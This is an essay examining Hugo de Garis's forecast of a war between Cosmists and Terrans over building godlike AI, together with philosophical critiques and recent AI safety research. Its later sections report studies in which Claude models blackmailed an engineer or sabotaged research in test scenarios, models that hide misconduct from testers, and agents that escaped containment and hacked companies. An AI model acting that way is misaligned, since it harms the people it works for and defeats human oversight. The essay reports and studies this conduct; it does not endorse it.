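# Hugo de Garis's dilemma: refusing to build godlike machines or risking billions of deaths

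## Hugo de Garis and the choice he says humanity will face

Hugo de Garis is a retired Australian computer scientist who spent about twenty years trying to build artificial brains while warning that such work might end in catastrophe. He predicts that this century's technology will let people build machines vastly more intelligent than themselves, and that humanity will split over whether to do so. Building them risks the extermination of humanity, but refusing keeps godlike beings from ever existing, which de Garis likens to killing a god. He expects the dispute to grow into a war that kills billions.

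### A builder of artificial brains

De Garis was born in Sydney in 1947, studied applied mathematics and theoretical physics, and moved to England in his early twenties. He tutored Cambridge undergraduates in mathematics, then worked in the computer industry in Belgium. He grew bored, and at forty he went back to university in Brussels for a doctorate in artificial intelligence. The fullest account of these years is a long chapter on his life and work in *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a draft of the book he published in print in 2005. He included the chapter so that readers could judge whether to believe him.

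He specialized in evolving neural networks, which are webs of simple artificial brain cells, instead of designing them. For his doctorate he used networks of 16 neurons, each connected to itself and to all the others, for a total of 256 connections. Eight binary digits set the strength of each connection, so a string of 2,048 digits described a whole network. The method starts with, say, a hundred random strings. Each string defines a network that moves a pair of simulated stick legs, and the program measures how far the legs walk. It then copies the strings that produced the best walkers, with a few random changes and some mixing between parents, and repeats the cycle hundreds of times until a network walks well. The engineer sets the test but doesn't need to understand the resulting circuit. De Garis considers this the method's great strength, but it is also one reason he thinks nobody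 could foresee how a very advanced machine would treat people.

He moved to Japan in 1992 and worked out that year how evolution of this kind might run directly in reprogrammable chips, at electronic speed. From a laboratory in Kyoto, he then announced that he would build an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001, and colleagues laughed. The engineer Michael Korkin built the resulting machine for him in Colorado. It could evolve a circuit of up to about a thousand neurons in a few seconds and handle 75 million neurons in all. By early 2001 there were four such machines, but he had not yet built the brain. De Garis admitted that he still had to join thousands of circuits into one, and that journalists were getting impatient.

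By then he had moved to Starlab, a private research laboratory in Brussels. It went bankrupt in 2001, and he spent the next five years at Utah State University. He then left for China, where he taught at universities in Wuhan and Xiamen. At Xiamen he directed a four-year, 3-million-yuan project to build a brain out of 15,000 evolved modules. He retired in 2010. According to *Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012), an interview page with a short biography, he then turned to studying graduate-level mathematics and physics and posting his lectures on YouTube.

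How far this record supports his forecast is another matter. De Garis hoped that his standing as a "professional brain builder" would help him raise the alarm, but he granted that the two need not be connected, since others might succeed where he failed. That seems right, and it cuts the other way as well: skill at evolving small circuits says little about the politics of the 2070s. He had tried to interest the Princeton philosopher Peter Singer in writing a book on the ethics of such machines. Singer replied that he could not decide between "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time". De Garis printed the reply in the draft and described himself there as at least "a competent crank". (Readers who open the draft will also come across contemptuous passages about Japan and about women who live on their husbands' earnings.)

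### The texts

De Garis was already raising this issue in the summer of 1989, before finishing his doctorate. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989), published in *AI Magazine*, he wrote that the politics of the twenty-first century would likely center on who or what was to be the dominant species on the planet. He called for a world conference on the subject.

De Garis wrote a companion article, *The 21st. Century Artilect*, that May, and the *Revue Internationale de Philosophie* published it the following year. In it, de Garis (1990) compared his colleagues to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom had thought hard about where splitting the atom would lead. He wrote that an atomic bomb at least has the advantage of being stupid, and that people control it. He worried about a machine that could alter its own structure at random, keep the alterations that worked, and so evolve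 far faster than any animal. People would be unable to judge the changes, because that would take a greater intellect than theirs. The builders' original moral rules might not last.

De Garis accepted that engineers would also make intelligent machines that stayed obedient, but he did not mean those machines. This settles by definition whether a machine could be far more intelligent than its makers and still reliably do as they ask, which other people would want to argue about.

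In the article, de Garis already raises the possibility that refusing to build these machines would be wrong. He imagines a worldwide ban on developing them and asks whether it should last forever. He then asks whether one could argue that mankind has a duty to begin the next major phase of evolution, and that declining would be a "crime" on a cosmic scale. The wrong he has in mind here is a failure of duty, and he doesn't compare it with killing until the 2001 draft.

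In the article, de Garis also described two factions, the "Cosmists", who would let the machines evolve freely, and the "Terras", who would oppose this. He expected a bitter conflict between them "on a planetary and military scale", though he gave no death toll. To avoid it, he suggested shipping the Cosmists to a distant planet where they could build the machines at their own risk, but he then objected that the machines might come back.

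By 1997 the Terras had become "Terrans". The programmer Hal Finney (1997) used the new name in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* when he summarised an interview that de Garis had given to *Wired*, and complained in passing that the terminology was confusing. In February 2001 the argument appeared on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001), an essay de Garis wrote while still at Starlab. Its title is close to the slogan that ends the first chapter of his book draft from the same year.

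People read the draft online before the printed book came out, or at about the same time. Stanford University's *ai future* (2004), a student web page, calls it an "on-line book". The printed edition followed in 2005 as *The Artilect War: Cosmists vs. Terrans*, with a further subtitle about a bitter controversy over building such machines. The 2001 draft remains the fullest freely available text, and its wording may differ from the book's.

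De Garis condensed the book into a short paper for a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, the attempt to build machines with the breadth of human thought. The paper, also called *The Artilect War*, sets out each camp's arguments point by point and gives the steps to war in order. Its only reference is to the 2005 book.

### What the terms mean

An *artilect*, short for "artificial intellect", is a machine of godlike intelligence, far above the human level. De Garis's estimate of the gap appears in the 2008 paper. He takes the human brain to have about 10¹¹ neurons with some 10⁴ connections each, and each connection to carry at most about 10 bits a second, which gives a total of 10¹⁶ bits a second. He then imagines a hand-held device that stores one bit on each of its 10²⁴ atoms and can switch an atom in 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. He puts its speed at roughly 10⁴⁰ bits a second, although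 these figures multiply to 10³⁹. An artilect the size of an asteroid would reach 10⁵² bits a second, a trillion trillion trillion times the rate of the brain.

These are processing speeds, and de Garis knows that speed alone is not intelligence, though colleagues had accused him of forgetting it. He argues that nature has already assembled molecules into intelligent, conscious beings, so science can learn how to do it, and that neuroscience will eventually supply the design. He expected hardware to store one bit per atom by about 2020, but commercial memory is nowhere near that. The fear of extermination does not depend on reaching a factor of 10³⁶, however, because a machine that could defeat humanity would be enough.

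A *Cosmist* is someone who favours building artilects despite the risk to humanity. De Garis chose the word in the 1990 article because the artilects would probably leave Earth for the cosmos. By 2001 he was explaining it by the outlook of Cosmists themselves, who see human affairs on a cosmic scale and find them small. The term is unrelated to the older Russian movement of the same name. A *Terran*, from the Latin for earth, opposes building artilects because human survival comes first. Terrans hold that the only way to eliminate the risk is never to build them.

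De Garis uses *Cyborg* for a person who wants to become an artilect by adding components to their brain. The 2001 draft leaves open whether Cyborgs are a third camp or a branch of the Cosmists, while the 2008 paper lists them separately. Terrans would see little difference, because a few cubic millimetres of advanced circuitry could hold so much more computing power than the brain around it that the result would be what de Garis calls an "artilect in human disguise".

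De Garis uses *species dominance* to name the question of whether humans or artilects should be the most powerful species. He expects it to divide the 21st century as the question of who should own capital divided the 20th. He predicts that two groups of people, Cosmists and Terrans, will fight an *artilect war* over it in the second half of this century. He calls a war between humans and the artilects themselves a "species dominance war", and gives humans no chance of winning one. Terrans would fight the artilect war to prevent a species dominance war.

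*Gigadeath* means deaths in the billions. De Garis got the figure by extending a graph of deaths in major wars since Napoleon, a method that needs its own scrutiny. He applies the figure to any major war late in this century.

### The forecast

In de Garis's scenario, people buy household robots that clean, teach and keep them company, and replace them every few years with cleverer models, much as they replaced their personal computers in the 1990s. The industry becomes the largest in the world, and rival armies, chiefly those of the United States and China, push the same technology for fear of falling behind. Owners then notice that the robots are catching up with them and ask whether the machines will stop at the human level. Alarm spreads, political parties form around the Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg positions, and the argument turns violent, with attacks on robot factories and the murder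 of company heads. The Terrans know they must act before artilects exist, because afterwards it will be too late to fight them. In the 2008 paper, they seize the world government that de Garis expects by mid-century and start killing the Cosmists and Cyborgs, by the million if necessary. The Cosmists have expected this and have weapons ready, and the war begins. The 2001 draft has a more elaborate plot, in which the Cosmists go underground after a global ban, build a colony on an asteroid under cover of some innocent-looking activity, and develop both artilects and a weapon better than anything on Earth.

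### The dilemma as de Garis states it

The rest of the draft's argument depends on a passage in its first chapter. De Garis writes there that the decision whether to build artilects "has a binary answer," since humanity can either build them or not. Building them means accepting the risk that they will wipe humanity out. They might do it because they saw people as pests, or out of indifference, as someone swats a mosquito without thinking about how intricate it is. They might also treat people well, but de Garis argues that nobody could be certain of that beforehand.

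De Garis describes not building godlike machines as "the decision not to build gods, a kind of 'deicide' (god killing)". Deicide ordinarily means killing a god who exists, but he extends it to deciding not to make one. He qualifies the word with quotation marks and "a kind of", and gives no argument in that passage for extending its meaning.

Terrans therefore call Cosmists "speciecidal monsters", people prepared to see the human species killed, and consider them worse than the dictators of the 20th century because far more people could die. Cosmists call Terrans "deicidal monsters". De Garis, who counts himself a Cosmist at heart and a Terran in public, uses both names.

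The two charges differ in how certain the harm is and who suffers it. Cosmists accept a risk of human extermination, of unknown size, but may end up harming nobody. If the Terrans get their way, the loss of the artilects is certain, but it falls on beings who never existed.

In the draft, de Garis pairs deicide with the extermination of humanity by artilects, and he usually reserves "gigadeath" for the toll of the war between people. Short versions of the dilemma tend to pair deicide with gigadeath instead, as if building artilects would itself cause the billions of deaths. Artilects can exterminate humanity only if somebody builds them, but the war could break out if two sides merely believe that somebody is about to, and it could kill billions even if no artilect is ever switched on.

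## The Cosmist case for building artilects

De Garis writes in the 2001 draft that the Cosmists' arguments will have to be overwhelmingly powerful because the survival of the human species is at stake. He offers six, beginning with the one he considers most important, and repeats them in the same order in the 2008 paper. The "Big Picture", "Scientific Religion" and "Building Artilect Gods" arguments give reasons to want artilects. The other three, about human curiosity, business and armies, are mostly predictions that people will build artilects whether or not they should.

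### The Big Picture

De Garis's Big Picture argument grows out of his habit of staring at the photographs of galaxies in his many astronomy books. He points out that the Sun is one of 200 billion stars in a galaxy that is itself one of billions, and that a human life lasts about 75 years in a universe that is billions of years old. He concludes that humans are "of zero significance on the cosmic scale". An artilect, by contrast, could live indefinitely, leave Earth, and spend billions of years working out how the universe functions, using phenomena that people could not understand even if the artilect tried to explain them.

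Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. A human life is extremely short and small compared with the universe.
2. Anything so short and small has no cosmic significance.
3. An artilect could live for billions of years, travel through the universe, understand it and change it, so it would have cosmic significance.
4. Where cosmic significance conflicts with human interests, cosmic significance should come first.
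5. Creating artilects therefore matters more than making sure that humanity survives.

De Garis defends his astronomical claims and describes at length what artilects could do. But the Cosmist conclusion also depends on two assumptions he doesn't defend: that humans are insignificant because they are small on a cosmic scale, and that cosmic significance should override the interests of living people.

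De Garis thinks most people are indifferent to the cosmos, but he predicts that those with higher IQs will lean towards Cosmism because they know more science. His evidence is that a high percentage of the young travellers he used to meet in youth hostels were university graduates. He admits that this is a guess, and even a correct guess about who will accept the Cosmist argument would not make the argument sounder.

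### Does size matter?

In *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane (2013) asks why the vastness of the universe makes people feel unimportant, and concludes that the feeling is mistaken. He quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that Isaac Newton was much smaller than a hippopotamus. Kahane argues that if pain is bad because of how it feels, it is equally bad whatever the size of the universe and wherever in it the pain occurs. The same goes for anything with intrinsic value, which depends only on the thing's own properties.

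Kahane grants that the feeling is not just a confusion about value, because significance is different from value. A thing is significant if it has, or brings about, enough value to deserve attention, and this depends on what else is in view. A stain on your suit is a nuisance, but it deserves no attention if you have just witnessed a tragedy. A wider view of the universe can shrink humanity's significance in the same way, but only if it takes in other things that matter, which empty space and lifeless gas giants do not. If there is no life beyond Earth, Kahane argues, then nothing else in the universe has value, and human beings have immense cosmic significance. Their rarity might even make them more valuable, as it does the last surviving statue of its kind.

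De Garis considers it almost certain that countless civilizations have evolved and built artilects to replace themselves, because the laws of physics and chemistry are the same everywhere. He thinks those artilects would find humans as uninteresting as humans find moss, and that humans may be too stupid to notice them. This is his answer to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked where all the extraterrestrials were.

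Kahane notes that there is no evidence yet of life elsewhere. If de Garis is right that the universe already contains an enormous population of older artilects, humanity matters less than it would if it were alone, but so do any artilects it might build. If he is wrong and the universe is otherwise empty, building artilects would endanger the only thinking beings in it. A Cosmist could answer that artilects would add the most value to an empty universe. That may be true, but it is a claim about the value of artilects and has nothing to do with the smallness of people.

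Making a being larger or longer-lived doesn't help either. The philosopher John Danaher (2013), in *Are we cosmically insignificant?*, agrees with Thomas Nagel (1971) that scale has little bearing on meaning or value. In his classic article on the absurd, Nagel asked whether a life that is absurd when it lasts seventy years would be any less absurd if it lasted forever, or if the person living it filled the universe. De Garis's artilects would live forever, but they wouldn't come close to filling the universe. One ten kilometres across would be about 6,000 times as long as a person is tall, but the Milky Way would still be about a hundred thousand trillion times wider than it. So if humans are insignificant because they are small, artilects are too.

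De Garis's appeal to the indifference of the universe has a similar problem. He asks whether wiping out the human race would matter from the galactic point of view, and answers that the universe "wouldn't give a damn". Presumably it would be just as indifferent to artilects. If that indifference shows that the loss of humanity is unimportant, it also shows that a failure to build artilects is unimportant, yet de Garis calls such a failure a greater tragedy than the war he fears.

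A daydream in the draft shows where the argument goes wrong. De Garis imagines a viewer looking at a room-sized hologram of the Andromeda galaxy and zooming in on one star, then on a blue planet with oceans. The viewer is disappointed to find that the planet is Earth, even though the hologram shows another galaxy, and then zooms in further on a young couple having a picnic in a park. For Kahane, the cosmic standpoint is a view of everything at once, not a view from very far away. Someone who took it would still know about the couple, and if there is no life elsewhere, life on Earth might be the only thing worth looking at.

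### The best Cosmist reply

A Cosmist would make a better case by appealing to mental capacities than to size. Most people believe that humans matter more than mice, and Kahane lists the grounds philosophers have given for ranking humans above other animals. Some point to thought, love or rational agency. Others hold that only sentience, the capacity to feel, ultimately matters, but almost all of them add that intelligence and self-awareness give humans a far greater capacity for well-being. A Cosmist can accept all of this and argue that a being with vastly more of the same qualities ought to rank above people as people rank above mice. Its long life and its reach would then matter because they gave it more to discover and enjoy.

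De Garis writes that human brains can do things mouse brains cannot, and that an artilect would have untold capacities of its own. A Cosmist can add that humanity will eventually die out anyway, while artilects might keep something valuable going for billions of years. The Cosmist needs to show only that the possible good is great enough, and the danger small enough, to justify the gamble, which doesn't require calling human life worthless. This is a serious argument, and it would appeal to many people who find the talk of galaxies silly.

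But this argument requires artilects to have an inner life. Kahane imagines God choosing between a barren universe full of elaborate canyons that nobody will ever see and a dull-looking one that contains sentient beings, and he thinks God should clearly create the second. An artilect that processed information but felt nothing would be much like the canyons. De Garis believes that science can build conscious machines, but he measures artilects by their processing speed, which doesn't show whether they are conscious.

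The reply also has to show why the worth of artilects would make it permissible to endanger people. Few of those who rank humans above mice would let a brilliant person gamble with the lives of ordinary people. The Cosmist needs either a principle that permits this when the difference in worth is great enough, or the consent of the people at risk, and de Garis supplies neither. He does give numbers for a separate question, how much greater an artilect's worth might be.

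### A religion for scientists

De Garis despises traditional religion and describes souls, miracles and virgin births as superstitions from before the age of science. But when he wrote the draft he was in his fifties, his friends were dying, and he was growing more interested in why people are religious. He had read that virtually all of the planet's 5,000 to 10,000 cultures invented their own gods, which he took as a sign that the hunger for religion is very common. He thought Cosmism could satisfy that hunger in people like him because it offers awe and a purpose in life without asking anyone to believe something that science rules out. Its god doesn't exist yet, but engineers could build it. He says he was deeply moved the day this idea came to him.

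The draft describes an artilect that might form a hollow shell around a star and absorb all of its energy. It could turn one chemical element into another, rebuild matter as computing material, and run evolutionary experiments on some parts of itself while other parts examined the results. De Garis estimates that if ten billion people take ten years to double what humanity knows, and each brain processes 10¹⁶ bits a second, the doubling takes about 10³⁵ bits of processing. An artilect running at 10⁵⁵ bits a second could do that much work 10²⁰ times every second. The estimate treats knowledge as a product of processing alone, but scientists also have to wait for experiments to finish and for events, such as the explosion of a distant star, that faster thinking would not bring about sooner.

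De Garis's artilects are godlike because they are powerful, knowledgeable and immortal, but he does not list goodness among their qualities. He calls the artilect an object of worship to someone like himself, even though he thinks it might exterminate humanity. Christians, Jews and Muslims generally believe that the god they worship is good as well as powerful. Power alone is a reason to fear something, and it's hard to see why it would also be a reason to create it.

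De Garis made his preference explicit ten years later in *From cosmism to deism* (de Garis, 2011), an essay for Ray Kurzweil's website. Our Sun is about 5 billion years old and the universe 13.7 billion, so he reasons that intelligent life may have arisen around much older stars and built artilects long ago. The physicist Alan Guth has worked out a mathematical model of how to create a baby universe. If a human can conceive of this, de Garis argues, perhaps an artilect could do it, and perhaps one made ours. He finds further support in the constants of physics, which seem finely tuned to permit life, and in how deeply mathematical the laws of nature are. He acknowledges the rival explanation that there are a great many universes and people inevitably find themselves in one where they can live.

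De Garis distinguishes deism, belief in a designer of the universe, from theism, belief in a designer who also cares about individual humans. He is open to deism but calls theism ridiculous. Political violence killed 200 to 300 million people in the twentieth century, he writes, and presumably millions of them believed that their god would look after them. All of this rests on a series of conjectures, and de Garis concedes that humans might never learn of the universes that artilects create. Still, it raises the stakes for a Cosmist, since refusing to build artilects might prevent whole universes from existing. De Garis uses the suffering in this universe as evidence that nobody kind is in charge of it, but he doesn't ask whether the artilects' universes would contain as much cruelty and disease.

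### Geraci's reading

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, thinks that writing of this sort inherited its structure from ancient apocalyptic texts. Early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic believers felt alienated from the world, longed for a new heavenly one, and expected to receive purified bodies to live in there. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found all three elements in popular books on robotics and artificial intelligence. In these books, the alienation comes from having a body that learns slowly and dies. The new world is virtual, and people enter it by uploading their minds into machines.

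*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) uses Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec as its main examples and places de Garis's 2005 book among the texts that support them. Geraci cites the book for de Garis's complaint that creatures made of protein can never think as well or live as long as machines, his suggestion that the rise of such machines may be inherent in the laws of physics, and his belief that the change would be morally good.

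De Garis fits the pattern only in part. He feels the alienation and wants something greater than human life to exist. But the apocalyptic believer expects God to defeat evil and reward the faithful, and de Garis promises the faithful no such thing. He considers becoming an artilect, starting with 10 per cent more intelligence so that he could enjoy string theory with less effort, and then adding more. He then realizes that the added machinery would overwhelm whatever was left of him, so that his old self would in a sense die. He decides that he might as well build an artilect from scratch and think of it as his child. He also compares it to a pyramid, as something magnificent to leave behind, although an artilect, unlike a pyramid, might kill its builders' descendants.

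Geraci argues that religious hopes influence public debate and research funding whether or not they are plausible, so people should discuss them openly. He doesn't claim that a forecast is false because its author has religious motives. De Garis openly calls Cosmism a religion. Geraci also shows that people can bring religion and robots together without expecting an apocalypse. In Japan, where de Garis began his brain-building project, Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots.

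It is uncertain how many people the new religion might attract. When Geraci surveyed robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one book of the kind he calls Apocalyptic AI, mostly by Moravec or Kurzweil. Many people at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, told Geraci they had never discussed these ideas before.

### Reasons to build and predictions of building

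De Garis expects Cosmism to produce fanatics. He compares it to the faith that drove Arab armies across North Africa, mentions the Crusades, and says that it will help to bring about the artilect war. He presents this fanaticism as evidence that the argument for Cosmism is strong, because he often calls an argument strong when he means that it will move people. This confuses whether an argument will move people with whether they ought to accept it, which he does most often in the second half of his list.

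In the "Human Striving" argument, de Garis traces curiosity to evolution. Apes and early humans who explored their surroundings learned faster and were more likely to survive, though exploring killed some of them. He argues that their descendants climbed Everest because they could, and will build artilects for the same reason. He adds that people in a rich and peaceful world would become bored and need a new goal. But boredom would be a strange reason to risk extinction when there are other planets to explore and diseases to cure.

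The "Economic Momentum" argument builds on de Garis's forecast of increasingly clever household robots. Once millions of livelihoods depend on such products, he thinks, it will be very hard to stop making them more intelligent. He expects company heads, who will have put their lives and egos into the work, to make the machines seem "warm and fuzzy" to calm the public. He based this partly on executives he had met at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

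De Garis considers the "Military Momentum" argument stronger still. He argues that because the United States and China are racing each other, public opposition will only drive the research into secrecy. Weapons laboratories might shelter Cosmists who had lost their civilian jobs, and even screen young researchers for Cosmist opinions.

De Garis calls the economic and military arguments "passive", meaning that they will have their effect even if no Cosmist ever makes them. That describes a forecast. Someone can foresee artilects without approving of them, just as a criminologist can be certain that there will be murders next year without approving of any. De Garis makes the general point himself when he ends the previous chapter by warning that "can does not imply ought". A general who fears a rival has a reason to want better weapons, and so does the rival, but this gives humanity as a whole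 no reason to want artilects. These forecasts would affect what people should do only if nobody could stop the development, because deciding to refuse would then have little point.

### Others who welcome successors

Moravec looked forward to machines taking over from people before de Garis did, arguing in *Mind Children* (1988) that they would overtake humanity and spread through the universe. Geraci recounts that Moravec expected humans to live comfortably, supported by robots, and then to join them by uploading their minds. Moravec thought a copy of a person's neural pattern would be as good as the original, whereas de Garis expects the person to disappear in the larger machine. Moravec also relied on the market to keep machines friendly, since "antisocial software would sell poorly". De Garis expects companies to sell friendly machines too, but he doesn't think they would stay friendly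 once they were far more intelligent than their owners.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and reward, is closer to de Garis in his cosmic outlook but much more cheerful. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and recommends embracing it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. He warns against centralized control based on fear, which is roughly what the Terrans want. De Garis shares the pride, but he thinks the fear is reasonable and has nightmares himself. Sutton was still discussing the theme in September 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* closed with a part called "Succession to AI".

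The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella sets a condition that is missing from de Garis's Cosmism. He wants humanity to give way only to what he calls a "worthy successor", a machine with morally valuable qualities such as consciousness. This addresses the worry that an artilect might feel nothing, although people would still need a way to test for consciousness before giving way.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel uses de Garis's term "Cosmism" for something gentler. In *What Is Cosmism?*, part of a manifesto, he calls it a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos. He asks its followers to pursue joy, growth and freedom for themselves and all beings, which a person could do while siding with the Terrans against building artilects.

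The word has since taken on an even broader meaning. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres included cosmism in a group of seven overlapping beliefs, along with transhumanism and longtermism, that they think is driving the race to build human-level AI. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) reports that Torres regards the group as effectively a "secular religion", large enough to contain rival accounts of how the world will end, and that critics find the grouping too broad or slanted to be useful. The critics have a point about cosmism, because calling an AI developer a cosmist in this sense does not show whether they want joy for all beings or would risk everyone's life to build a god.

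## The Terran case for stopping artilects, by force if necessary

De Garis sides with the Cosmists, and in the Terran chapter of the 2001 draft he admits that he picked the two camps' names to favour his own side, because "Cosmist" suggests a wide view and "Terran" an inward-looking one. But he promises to argue for the Terrans as passionately as he did for the Cosmists, and says this isn't hard because he finds their case very powerful too. He gives them five arguments, and in the 2008 paper he adds a sixth, about timing. The arguments start from the claim that nobody may gamble with humanity's survival, which most people would accept, and end with the claim that Terrans must kill the Cosmists, perhaps millions of them, before the first artilect exists.

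### Survival and fear

For Terrans, the survival of the human species is not negotiable. De Garis expects them to be horrified when Cosmists start discussing how small a risk of extermination would be "acceptable". Terrans think it madness to gamble with a species that has been to the moon, built computers and composed symphonies. They conclude that artilects must never exist, because only then is the risk of extermination by them certain to be zero.

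Artilects would pose some risk of extinction, but that alone doesn't justify banning them. People accept a small risk of death whenever they drive, and governments that keep nuclear weapons accept some risk to whole nations. If zero were the only acceptable risk, almost nothing would be permissible, including a ban on artilects, which could lead to the war de Garis predicts. A stronger Terran argument is that extinction is permanent and kills everyone, so anyone who wants to risk it needs very good evidence that the risk is tiny. Cosmists could at least try to provide that evidence.

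In his "Fear of Difference" argument, de Garis says he thinks evolution gave people an instinctive fear of unfamiliar things that appear suddenly, such as a wild animal or a poisonous spider. He expects this fear to grow as household robots approach human intelligence. His Terrans argue that if several billion people dread their robots, their lives are worse, and that this is a reason to stop making robots smarter whether or not the fear is well founded. De Garis calls this one of the strongest Terran arguments but also a more irrational one, so by "strong" he must again mean that it will move people. Widespread dread does real harm. But de Garis notes in the same chapter that fear of difference may play a role in racism, and a majority's fear of a minority doesn't justify getting rid of the minority.

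The same fear turns the Terrans against Cyborgs. In the 2008 paper, de Garis expects parents to be horrified at the idea of their children becoming artilects and therefore utterly alien to them. Some Cyborgs hope to prevent the conflict by having everyone become an artilect in small steps. In the draft, he calls this naive because it would work only if everyone changed at the same rate, and millions or perhaps billions of people would not want to change much.

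### Risk without consent

De Garis writes the "Cosmist Inconsideration" argument as an angry speech. The speaker tells the Cosmists that their experiment concerns everyone, because artilects that killed their makers could then kill everybody else. The Terrans will therefore forbid the work everywhere, even in deep space, since the artilects could travel back. Anyone who tries to exceed the legal limit on machine intelligence will face life in prison or execution. If a Cosmist colony declares independence, the Terrans will destroy it with nuclear weapons.

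Without the threats, this is the best of the Terran arguments. A mountaineer may risk her own life to reach a summit but may not drag a stranger up with her, and that principle doesn't depend on how noble humans are or how they compare with artilects. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, similarly sorts dangerous products by whom they endanger. If a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, he would generally leave the decision to them and the company. If it might kill bystanders, as cigarette smoke might, different cities or countries can try different laws, and people can decide where to live. If it kills people on the other side of the planet, governments have to settle the matter by treaty, and he puts superhuman AI in this group.

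Some people who have built AI systems make the same complaint. Jacob Coxon, who had worked for the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both of "gambling with our lives". *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (Geudens, 2026) reports that the warning drew more than 100 million views within days.

But consent can't mean that everyone on Earth has to agree. Aircraft fly over the houses of people who never agreed to it, and very occasionally one crashes on them. Most people accept this because the risk is tiny, nearly everyone benefits, and they can vote for governments that regulate airlines. None of this would be true of a few hundred Cosmists working in secret on an asteroid. Some of it might be true if a well-informed public voted to build artilects, though the outvoted minority could still die for a project they had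 opposed. On this argument, then, people at risk have a claim to a say in the decision and a good reason to stop anyone who goes ahead without asking, but they don't yet have a right to kill.

### Why nobody could read an artilect's attitudes

De Garis bases the "Unpredictable Complexity" argument on his own work evolving small networks. The human brain has so many connections between its cells that he doubts engineers could ever work out how to connect an artificial one to get the behaviour they want. He therefore thinks anyone building an artilect will have to evolve it as he evolved his networks, by random changes and repeated testing. This method uses only the test score, so a circuit can keep improving after it has become too complicated for any human to design. De Garis calls this "complexity independence".

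De Garis usually didn't try to find out how his own evolved circuits worked. He writes that analysing one would have been tedious but perhaps possible, and would not have helped him design the next. The builders of an artilect would be far worse off, because they could not predict from its structure how it would treat people. The artilect would keep evolving additions to itself at electronic speed, and probably wouldn't understand its own behaviour either.

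The Terrans conclude that nobody can calculate the probability that artilects will turn on humanity. The risk may therefore be large, which they take as one more reason not to run it. Cosmists might reply that manufacturers can test the early machines before selling them. The Terrans answer that testing a machine of human intelligence or above is itself dangerous, because the machine might suddenly improve itself beyond anyone's control.

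### From evolved circuits to trained models

De Garis has so far been wrong about the method. Developers of today's leading systems use gradient descent rather than random mutation. This procedure calculates which way to nudge each of the billions of numbers in a neural network to bring the network's output a little closer to the target, which is far more efficient than trying random changes. But the resulting networks are hard to understand for the same reason de Garis's circuits were, which is that a test score shaped them rather than an engineer. Yudkowsky writes of "hundreds of billions of inscrutable numbers". The online *Resources for Chapter 2* of a book he wrote with Nate Soares are titled "Grown, Not Crafted".

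Researchers can now understand a little of what happens inside AI systems that were grown rather than designed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps inside one of the company's Claude models as it answered questions. They found that when the model writes a rhyming couplet, it picks the rhyme word before composing the line. It also adds two numbers by one method but, when asked how, describes the different method children learn at school. Their tools gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. De Garis's Terrans thought even this much was impossible in practice, but researchers are still far from being able to determine a machine's attitude to humanity.

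Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied AI attitudes by experiment in *Teaching Claude Why*, putting Claude models into fictional scenarios in which they could achieve a goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging research. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked at least as well, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour.

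This evidence partly supports the Terrans. Training can change how a model treats people, even in situations quite unlike the training examples, so a model's conduct isn't just luck. But the researchers learned which training worked by trying it, much as de Garis tested his circuits. They don't fully understand why some of it worked, and they acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out situations where Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

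Good examples don't determine what a model will learn from them, either. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment fine-tuning, the training meant to instil good conduct. The models could still end up with different values, depending on which documents the researchers had trained them on earlier.

The Terrans' worry about testing looks better supported than it did in 2001. Yudkowsky notes that the latest models can usually recognise a test and may try to hide misconduct from the tester. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) lists incidents from summer 2026 in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped containment at OpenAI, got onto the internet and hacked other companies. These agents were far from being artilects, but the people best placed to contain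 them still failed to do so.

The argument's weakest step is inferring that the risk is unknowable because the design is unreadable. Insurers can't read drivers' minds, but they can estimate how many will crash because they have records of millions of drivers. Nobody has such records for artilects, so any estimate is a judgement. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes two researchers' estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, thinks the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade is above 10 per cent. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that people would be dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally within a year because AI had slipped out of human control.

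The two figures are about different things, and neither is a measurement. But if they are anywhere near right, they give people a much better reason to stop than the Terrans' claim that nobody can predict how artilects will behave. That claim is also a problem for the Terrans, because it means they can't predict this either, yet they propose to kill people because of what artilects might do.

### The first strike

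De Garis first presents the Terrans as people defending themselves. He writes that if a burglar starts killing your family and you shoot him, a jury will be sympathetic. He then imagines a political leader whose citizens are being killed by a foreign dictator. The leader sends in troops and accepts some thousands of enemy deaths to prevent a bigger war in which the country would lose far more lives. The Terrans reason the same way about the Cosmists, with the whole species at stake.

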